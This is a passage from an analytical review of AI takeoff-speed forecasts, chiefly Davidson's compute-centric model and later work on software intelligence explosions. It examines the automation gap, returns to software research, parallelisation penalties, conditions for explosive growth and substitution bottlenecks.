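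Davidson's personal forecasts, which also allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the FTM omits, change similarly. With a median requirement of 10³⁶, Davidson gives even odds that takeoff lasts less than three years. With 10³¹, the probability rises to about 70%, and Davidson gives a 40% chance that it lasts less than a year.

### Evidence on the size of the gap

Davidson combines several kinds of indirect evidence to estimate the gap at 1 to 8 OOMs, with a best guess of 4. An image from the roboticist Hans Moravec helps explain the gap. All cognitive tasks form a landscape, where each task's area represents its economic value and its height represents how hard it is for AI. As AI improves, water rises and covers more of the land. The gap is the rise in water level between covering 20% of the land and covering all of it.

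Schneider-Joseph recommended this image in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The document is unsigned, but Davidson credits him with the idea. He mainly objects that some of the evidence does not measure differences in height on this map.

**Scaling between model generations.** GPT-3 used about 100 times as much computation in training as GPT-2. Davidson allowed another factor of three for better algorithms, which makes the step about 2.5 OOMs. Based on how much more GPT-3 could do, Davidson guessed that two more steps of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. Davidson then reduced this gap to about 4 OOMs because developers had since learned to get more from each operation by balancing model size against the amount of training data.

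Within a single skill the distance can be much shorter. In the board game Go, 4 to 9 doublings of training compute (1 to 3 OOMs) improved DeepMind's AlphaGo systems by as much as the difference between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player. Schneider-Joseph thinks such comparisons are the wrong kind of evidence, because AI has already passed the best people in some fields while hardly starting in others. The width of the human range in one field is therefore weak evidence about the distance between fields. The Go figure also includes amateurs whom nobody would pay to play. Davidson acknowledges this, and counting only professional skill reduces the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

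Comparisons between fields come closer to measuring the gap. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT models' benchmark scores and found that mastering the hardest benchmarks would take 4 to 5 OOMs more training compute than mastering the easiest. Davidson lowered this to 3 OOMs to account for more efficient training, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than language tests. Training compute also differs greatly between types of AI. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took some 20,000 times as much compute to train. Schneider-Joseph points out that these differences could add up. If language tasks alone span 4 OOMs, and tasks that need AlphaStar's kind of training require another 4, the full gap exceeds 8.

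Davidson reads studies of people as showing that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Multiplying brain size by ten takes about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points. That could take someone from an IQ of 45, which Davidson supposes is too low for 20% of cognitive tasks, to 155, which might be enough for all of them. If training compute grows with the square of model size, a model ten times larger needs 100 times the compute, so the gap is 2 OOMs. If a larger brain learns from no more experience than a smaller one, compute grows only tenfold and the gap is 1 OOM. Schneider-Joseph favours the smaller figure for comparisons between people, because he knows of no evidence that people with bigger brains learn from more data.

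Measurements of AI models give a wider gap than brain data does. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with a known spread of human scores, such as the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. From this and later results in programming and mathematics, Redwood estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, with "huge error bars". One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so Davidson's 110 points would take about 6 OOMs at that rate. Redwood's reading of the brain data is 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, at which the same gain would take 1.2 to 3.7 OOMs.

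Both calculations treat ability as a single quantity, but AI can take over some tasks long before it matches the general ability of the people who do them. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies seven-digit numbers that hardly anyone can multiply in their head. For this reason, Davidson raises the estimate based on human brains to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph accepts the IQ evidence only as a loose minimum, because AI must master both tasks that are hard for people and tasks that are unusually hard for machines.

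**The difficulty of partly automating jobs.** An AI that can write a presentation from a neatly formatted plan is of little use if someone has to spend an hour producing the plan. Davidson gives an example with 100 basic tasks, where each job needs 90 of them. If handing over part of a job only becomes practical once AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks, AI would master almost nine tenths of the basic tasks before it took over part of any typical job. Soon afterwards, it could do nearly every job completely. This narrows the gap between partial and full automation, though Davidson gives no figure. The effect would be smaller if takeoff lasted decades, because firms would have time to reorganise work around weaker AI.

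**Horizon length.** If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from feedback after ten seconds of work, but needs feedback after a month of work to learn the rest, the difference in horizon length alone makes the gap about 5 orders of magnitude. If the horizon went from one second to one year, the gap would be 7.5. Davidson gives this argument little weight because the usefulness of horizon length as a concept is debatable and AGI might not need a much longer horizon.

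The length of tasks that AI can complete, which is different from horizon length, provides a rough check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. By its conversion, the annual improvement in the best models corresponds to completing tasks 7.6 times as long. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Together these imply that handling tasks ten times as long takes about 1.3 OOMs more effective compute, so moving from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month would need about 3 OOMs. This assumes that both trends continue and that the remaining tasks are hard mainly because they are long.

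The table lists Davidson's estimate from each kind of evidence and the weight Davidson gave it on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Size of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between fields | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Scaling within one field | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
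| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Narrower, by an unstated amount | 4 |

Davidson did not publish a formula for combining these, but a weighted average of the five numerical rows is 4.2 OOMs, close to the best guess of 4. Schneider-Joseph objects to averaging because several of the estimates are minimums. If a gap is at least 2 OOMs by one argument and at least 5 by another, it is at least 5. On that reasoning, 4 is too low unless the difficulty of partly automating jobs narrows the gap considerably.

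That objection is convincing for the brain evidence, so a gap near one order of magnitude needs other support. Evidence from partial automation is the best candidate because it concerns actual tasks in the economy. The upper end of the range has better support, from differences between fields, but this evidence is also indirect because the estimates come from benchmarks and games rather than paid work.

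### When harder full automation brings early automation forward

The FTM calculates the effective compute required for each level of automation, including the 6% that triggers wake-up, from the training requirement and the gap between partial and full automation. Oddly, raising the compute estimate for full automation a thousandfold while leaving the estimate for 20% automation unchanged makes wake-up happen about two and a half years earlier in the model.

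Let *T* be the requirement for full automation and *g* the gap, both in orders of magnitude. The code places each level of automation a fixed multiple of *g* below *T* and interpolates linearly between levels. The last two columns give the effective compute for each level as a power of ten.

| Tasks AI can do | Rule | *T* = 36, *g* = 4 | *T* = 39, *g* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | *T* | 36 | 39 |
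| 50% | *T* − 0.57*g* | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | *T* − *g* | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | *T* − 1.21*g* | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | *T* − 1.36*g* | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| 0% | *T* − 1.5*g* | 30 | 28.5 |

The 6% level, which marks wake-up, is at *T* − 1.33*g*. If *T* and *g* both rise by one OOM, the 20% level stays the same, but the 6% level falls by a third of an OOM. If both rise by three OOMs, the 6% level becomes ten times lower. This happens because the rule widens the gap between 6% and 20% in proportion to *g*.

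The same thing can happen even if 20% automation also becomes harder. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ operations and a gap of 2 OOMs. Changing these to 10³³ and 5 OOMs makes 20% automation about three times as hard, yet wake-up still comes earlier.

Davidson's defence is that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too, other things being equal. This is a sensible default for someone who is unsure how widely tasks vary. It fails for someone who has learned something only about the hardest tasks, for example that they need far more expensive training than language models do, because that would not make the easiest tasks any easier.

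One critic of the model tested how much the rule matters by rewriting it so that the levels below 20% no longer depend on the gap. With *T* = 39 and *g* = 7, takeoff lasts about 11 years under the new rule and 8.6 under the original. Part of the difference is probably because the new rule also makes 50% automation about 50 times harder in this case, so AI has to get further before it helps research as much. If some algorithmic trick delivers full automation soon after the 20% level, the gap is close to zero, takeoff lasts just over nine months, and changing the rule adds only 0.1 years. The choice of rule therefore affects takeoff length mainly when the gap is wide.

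The critic also questioned two general conclusions Davidson drew from the model. One is that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. This is true in the FTM when only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap in reality may affect other inputs too. For example, obstacles to automation could widen the gap to 7 OOMs, make it harder for AI labour to replace human labour in research, and prevent developers from using more running time to make up for less training. With all three changes, the FTM gives both a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

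The other conclusion is that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. Davidson reasons that AI is already improving quickly, so its capabilities should grow a great deal in a decade. The critic describes a counterexample in which AI automates the easy tasks quickly but developers lack good training data for the rest. Investors then lose interest, and takeoff is long even though AGI requires only a modest amount of computation. The FTM has no input for data, and Davidson accepts that takeoff could be slower if data takes a long time to gather. The link between low training requirements and fast takeoff therefore depends on computation being the main constraint.

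### What training runs in 2026 imply

Recent training runs have been smaller than many outsiders supposed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At about the same time, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of how the company's models have improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心 reports that the charts include three unreleased models, the latest considerably more capable than any Anthropic has released.

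The FTM's training requirements are in 2020 terms, so 10²⁶ operations must be converted before the two can be compared. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Over six years, that is a gain of 6⁶, or about 47,000, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ with 2020 algorithms. This is half the median requirement in the FTM's low simulation, but more than 5 OOMs below the 10³⁶ in the main one.

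The answer depends heavily on the rate of improvement, as the table shows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10²⁶ operations in 2020 terms | OOMs below 10³¹ | OOMs below 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson's starting rate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Twofold | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Threefold | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The conversion assumes that the sixfold rate held in every year since 2020 and that gains on benchmarks carry over to the whole range of paid work. Ho and colleagues represent each model's capability by a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, do better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicts and worse on one that involves images.

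A further assumption is that better algorithms multiply computation by the same factor at any scale. Schneider-Joseph gives the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a counterexample. Its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. He calculates that a comparison made at 10²⁴ operations would understate the transformer's advantage at 10³⁶ by a factor of about 150.

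Even the base year is uncertain. Davidson states the requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI's description of the simulations refers to 2022. Starting from 2022 leaves only four years of algorithmic improvement, which reduces the requirement from 5 × 10³⁰ to about 10²⁹. Cotra's original estimate does not resolve this uncertainty. It relied partly on comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed, in a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020.

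If the sixfold conversion is right, it can be used to test the requirements. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 4 OOMs, the FTM's rule implies that AI trained with 5 × 10³⁰ operations can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, which is the level of wake-up. With a requirement of 10³¹ and a gap of 2.5 OOMs, it implies nearly 90%. If 90% is too high for the AI of 2026, either the requirement is above 10³¹ or algorithms have improved more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. These models are not yet AGI, so the conversion also rules out every requirement below 5 × 10³⁰, which removes a large part of the low simulation's distribution.

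The time left also depends heavily on which training requirement is chosen. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, so computation per training run has grown by about 3 OOMs since then. Better algorithms, at the sixfold annual rate, add 4.7 OOMs, which brings combined growth to about 1.3 OOMs a year. If that pace continued without any further help from AI, training runs would reach the equivalent of 10³¹ operations in about three months and 10³⁶ in about four years. If algorithms had only doubled in efficiency each year, the same calculation would give four years to reach 10³¹ and ten to reach 10³⁶.

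## Returns to research and the threshold between speeding up and slowing down

Extrapolating past growth leaves out AI's help with its own development. Once AI does much of the research, better software lets developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up progress. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more research. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

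Older technologies have loops of this kind too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI may contribute more to its successor than older technologies do. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the work that produces the next one.

### Deriving the threshold

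Let *R* be all the software research done so far and *S* the efficiency of software, with *S* = *R*ʳ. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*.

For *S* to double, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. Dividing the work by the speed gives

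length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last and has twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same amount of time. When *r* is 0.8, the research needed rises 2.4-fold while the number of researchers doubles, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. When *r* is 1.25, the research needed rises 1.7-fold, so each doubling takes 13% less time.

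The last two columns of the table give total times as multiples of the time the first doubling takes. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient (3 OOMs), and twenty make it about a million times as efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | 164 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
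| 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Small changes in *r* near the threshold of 1 matter far more than equal changes well above it. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the time for ten doublings from 14.5 to 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, a reduction of almost half. Raising it from 2.4 to 2.6 cuts the time from 2.95 to 2.84, or 4%. Near 1, a slight lengthening or shortening compounds over every later doubling. At 2.5, the first three doublings take up more than 70% of the total, so speeding up the later ones saves little time. Even an infinitely large *r* could only halve the length of each successive doubling, and ten doublings would still take almost twice as long as the first.

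If *r* is below 1, software progress slows when the feedback loop is the only thing driving it. In the FTM, the numbers of people and chips also keep growing, so software can continue to improve quickly with *r* at 0.8.

Above the threshold, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. With *r* at 1.25, they would all happen in less than eight times the time taken by the first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same threshold from a standard equation of growth economics, and is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real process would reach infinity. Ord also shows that the infinite result depends on assuming that progress follows a power law. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to *S* multiplied by its logarithm, growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite.

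### Why returns fall as software approaches its limits

No algorithm could match a top human expert while running on a pocket calculator, so software can improve only up to some limit, and returns must shrink as it approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, represent this by subtracting a constant from *r* at every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. They warn that this rule might make returns fall too slowly or too quickly.

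Under that rule, progress accelerates for the first 1 − 1/*r* of the distance to the limit, where *r* is the starting value. Acceleration ends when *r* drops below 1, which happens after a sixth of the distance if *r* starts at 1.2 and after three fifths if it starts at 2.5. The starting value determines both how sharply progress accelerates and how long the acceleration lasts. Raising it above about 2.5 hardly shortens the first ten doublings but can still prolong the acceleration.

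### The parallelisation penalty

The derivation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. In a more general version, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2ᵖ, where *p* is 1 if no effort is lost in these ways and lower if some is.

Davidson and Houlden use 0.3 as their central value of *p*. They start with a parallelisation penalty of 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for that number, and halve it because they attribute half of software progress to the computing power used in experiments. With *p* at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster.

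The penalty reduces the immediate speed-up when AI takes over research. Suppose a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The total amount of thinking rises 900-fold, but research speeds up only about 15-fold. The extra copies contribute a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Faster thinking contributes a larger factor, 30^0.5 or about 5.5, because a researcher who thinks faster does not get in anyone's way.

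The value of *p* also affects how the pace changes afterwards. Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. This factor is still 1 when *r* is 1, so a lower *p* leaves the threshold where it was but makes the speed-up above it and the slowdown below it more gradual.

| *r* | Ten doublings with no penalty (*p* = 1) | Ten doublings with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.6 | 12.8 |
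| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

With no parallelisation penalty, the slowest case takes more than eight times as long as the fastest, compared with about twice as long when *p* is 0.3. This may partly explain why the penalty ranks above returns to software research in Davidson's list. The penalty scales both the initial speed-up and the later acceleration, while *r* affects only what happens after the initial speed-up.

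The penalty is also part of *r*. Let β be the rate at which improvements get harder to find, so that each doubling of software slows a team of fixed size by a factor of 2^β. Then *r* = *p*/β. At the central values, *p* is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so *r* is 1.2. After each doubling of software, the larger AI workforce speeds up research by 23% and the harder problems slow it by 16%. The net gain is about 3.5%, which is only slightly above the threshold.

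The effect of a heavier penalty depends on whether β or *r* is held fixed. If β stays at 0.25, lowering the penalty exponent from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces *r* to 1, and lowering it to 0.4 reduces *r* to 0.8. Over the same range, the initial speed-up only falls from 15 to 11. If *r* stays fixed instead, the threshold does not move. Davidson and Houlden keep *r* fixed because it can be calculated directly from historical data, as the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. That ratio already includes any losses from human teams working in parallel. With *r* fixed, a heavier penalty implies that improvements get harder more slowly than they would under a lighter penalty.

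This reasoning only works if the penalty is the same for a billion AI researchers as for a thousand human ones. The economist Phil Trammell argues that it is not in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A constant penalty implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, implement and test the changes, usually over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds a variable to the model for the technology used to divide up research and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

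If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual threshold still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. In Trammell's model, historical data can therefore rule out an explosion if they show that *r* is below 1, but data on *r* can't establish that an explosion will happen.

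It is unclear how much this matters in the first years of automated research. AI systems can share code, experiment logs and entire working contexts without years of training, and Trammell expects that this could bring a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and measuring the group size at which the extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

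### Estimates for software and hardware

The FTM's best guess of 1.25 for software *r* is one uncertain growth rate divided by another. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI doubles every 2.5 years, or grows by 28% a year. An *r* of 1.25 then implies that cumulative research was growing by about 22% a year. Open Philanthropy's summary calls the estimate of research growth "shaky".

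The case for 2.5 depends on the first of those two rates. In most measurements from particular fields, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson followed Cotra in choosing a slower pace, to be conservative. Someone who thinks the measured pace applies to AGI could use a doubling time of 15 months, which would make *r* 2.5. Davidson estimated that faster software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also shorten takeoff.

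Choosing 2.5 on these grounds raises *r*, which cuts the time for ten doublings from 5.8 to 2.9 times the length of the first. It also halves the length of the first doubling, so ten doublings take a quarter of the time. An analysis that changes *r* alone would miss the second halving.

Davidson's figure of about 5 for hardware comes from comparing research spending with the fall in the price of computation. Returns are much lower in most of the economy. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) put them at 0.32 for technology in general. For software, their slides give about 1.3 for most of the programs studied and 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish. Both software figures come from one group's measurements, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

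Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the fullest case that *r* could be above 1 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argued that returns to software research could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate without more computing power. They relied heavily on data from Epoch AI, as did the later simulation by Davidson and Houlden. The best of these data concern computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers came with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Epoch AI's preliminary work on language models suggested a somewhat higher figure.

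### From measured returns to returns under automation

Computer vision in past decades is a poor match for a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to the figure of 1.4, which raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. They then assume the result could be up to three times too high or too low, with equal probability for equal proportional changes. The last column of the table applies the same spread to every intermediate figure to show how much each adjustment matters for the threshold.

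| Evidence or adjustment | Estimate of *r* | Chance that *r* exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 | 97% |
| Improvements made after training | 4 | 100% |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | 100% |
| No larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 | 74% |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 | 58% |

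The first adjustment is a response to the objection that efficiency benchmarks, which record how much less computation it takes to reach a given score, do not measure capability. Davidson and Houlden reply that the benchmarks understate the benefit, because developers can spend the savings on a more capable model. They count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Doubling training efficiency lets developers train a better model and also run it with less computation. Small machine-learning experiments suggest this is worth about 1.7 doublings of software and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and the adjustment uses 2.

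That reply is limited because it assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. Davidson and Houlden themselves call this assumption arguably aggressive, since developers may have to use much of the extra compute to generate good training data. The reply also assumes that progress in image recognition is some guide to progress in doing research. Halving 1.4, in line with Davidson's cautious 2023 guess about algorithms for AGI, would put the starting figure at 0.7.

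Ord points out that a model in which better software only allows more copies of the same AI describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards such a model as something like a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mixture of the two. The first adjustment in the table is an attempt to count some of that gain by converting extra intelligence into an equivalent number of copies.

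The other main objection is that computing power was also growing during the period used to estimate past returns, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips, which allowed more experiments. Davidson and Houlden lower *r* from 4 to 3 to account for this. They don't lower it further because they think the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a company could run did not rise. Improvements made after training also depend less on large experiments.

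More chips also allowed larger training runs. Some algorithms only work at very large scales, so each increase in scale may have made new easy discoveries available, which would not happen with a fixed stock of chips. To estimate this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which removes most of the benefit of new scales, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

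This is the largest of the three downward adjustments. Without it, the entire range for *r* would lie at or above 1 before the final step. It depends on a comparison between two studies of the same narrow task, and it may be slightly too large because OpenAI's method tracks a level of performance that needs less hardware over time. A downward correction is reasonable, but its size is very uncertain.

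The final adjustment allows for returns declining as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by 10 OOMs in total, so *r* falls by 0.17 for each OOM, and they expect about 3 OOMs of improvement in the six years to 2030. If algorithms became six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, software would improve by 4.7 OOMs over that period and *r* would fall to 0.9. But faster progress would also raise the initial estimate of *r*, unless research effort had grown equally fast. Evidence that algorithms are improving quickly therefore does not settle whether *r* will be above or below the threshold when AI takes over the research.

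### How fast and how large a software-driven takeoff might be

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company deploys AI that fully automates its research. They start with the company described above, which has 30 AI systems for each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company never pauses to check safety or let people catch up, and that its computing power stays constant. After each doubling of software, the simulation adds the time it took to the total and recalculates *r*. It draws four inputs at random.

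| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Estimates of the immediate speed-up come mainly from small surveys. In one, five researchers estimated an average tenfold speed-up of software progress when they judged the total directly, and 28-fold when they judged each source of improvement separately. In another, researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, and their answers imply a 21-fold speed-up. The simple model with the parallelisation penalty gives 15. Davidson and Houlden set the median lower, at 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

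The distance to the limits is even more speculative. A human's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ to train. Matching human learning would therefore cut training compute by about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or between 2 and 6 given the uncertainty. They add another 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on human learning, because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend few of their hours on relevant study, and have brains that evolved under physical constraints that software does not share. The total is 6 to 16 OOMs. Effective compute had recently been growing by about one OOM a year.

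The results compare progress in the simulation with recent progress from software and computing power combined.

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more before OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a wholly new approach to AI. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The broad conclusion stays the same when the simulation includes the time needed to retrain AI models or a gradual rise in automation.

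The simulation's probabilities of three and ten years of progress within one year mostly reflect the guess about the initial speed-up. In the simulation, software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, the chance of this would be the chance that the speed-up exceeds 6, which is 60% for the stated range. Ten years of progress would require a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. The simulation's figures are almost the same, at 57% and 18%, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out over a full year.

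Returns matter more for short bursts of progress. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress in four months and a 12% chance of ten years' progress. At a constant pace, those chances would be 21% and zero. The initial speed-up is therefore the most important input for forecasting whether AI will advance by several years within one year, while *r* and the limits matter more for forecasting a sudden jump within a few months.

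The simulation's range for the limits is probably too narrow. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers behind the simulation agreed that it was "totally fair" to say the true uncertainty was much greater. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic accelerations, but it would also allow limits closer than 6 orders of magnitude, which would end the acceleration early. The simulation also assumes a constant stock of chips, which is conservative because any growth in computing power would add to progress.

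### When software and hardware feedback combine

The software loop runs alongside others that pass through chip design, economic output and other research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these loops in one model and derive a condition for growth that keeps accelerating. In their plain-language account for World Commerce Review, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four researchers explain that this condition is met if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

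With the values from their 2025 slides, the condition is approximately

*r* × *a* + 5*b* + *c* + 0.5*d* > 1

where *a* is the share of tasks that AI does in software research, *b* the share in hardware research, *c* the share in producing goods and services, and *d* the share in other research.

Each term is the strength of one loop. Suppose AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research. Doubling AI labour then multiplies research input by 2^0.2, which is a fifth of a doubling. With returns of 5, this eventually doubles computation per dollar, which doubles AI labour again. That loop alone would be exactly at the threshold. The terms add because every loop increases the same stock of AI labour.

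If AI helps only with software research, the condition reduces to *r* × *a* > 1. AI must then do more than 80% of the research tasks for software progress to sustain its own acceleration if *r* is 1.25, but only more than 40% if *r* is 2.5. Returns to research therefore affect both how early in a takeoff this acceleration becomes self-sustaining and what happens after full automation.

Automating a small share of tasks outside software research lowers the threshold considerably. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in each of the other three areas, those areas contribute about 0.33, of which hardware accounts for 0.25. Software returns need to exceed only about 0.67, and even the chess engine's 0.825 is high enough. In a simple simulation with this amount of automation, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that this result still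 holds with bottlenecks from tasks AI can't do, if automation spreads fast enough.

The formula for the condition assumes that AI labour and human labour substitute for each other fairly easily, and it contains no measure of time. Hardware contributes so much because its returns are high, but a better chip design adds to the supply of AI labour only after the chips are manufactured. Cumulative hardware research also takes years to respond to a surge of investment. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, if annual spending on it suddenly grows at 17% a year instead of 5%, the cumulative total's growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. Hardware returns could therefore determine whether growth eventually explodes but still have little effect on a takeoff that lasts three years.

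## Work that AI cannot do, physical capital and compute for experiments

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth assumes that AI labour substitutes fairly easily for human labour. If production or research also needs people, machines or computing power that AI labour cannot replace, each addition of AI labour achieves less than the last. In the FTM, the input ρ (rho) determines how quickly these gains shrink.

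### How ρ sets the strength of a bottleneck

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson writes it for two inputs, physical capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, and α is the weight of capital, between 0 and 1. Output is calculated by raising each input to the power ρ, taking the weighted average, and raising that average to the power 1/ρ.

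When ρ is 1, output is a weighted average of the inputs, so enough of one can always make up for a lack of the other. Substitution gets harder as ρ falls. At 0 the formula becomes a geometric average, and output can still grow without limit if only one input does. Below 0, increasing only one input can raise output only up to a ceiling. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labour term vanishes as labour grows without limit, and output approaches α^(1/ρ) × *K*. If both inputs start at 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5, adding labour can raise output at most fourfold.

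Many studies report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

### What automating part of the work adds

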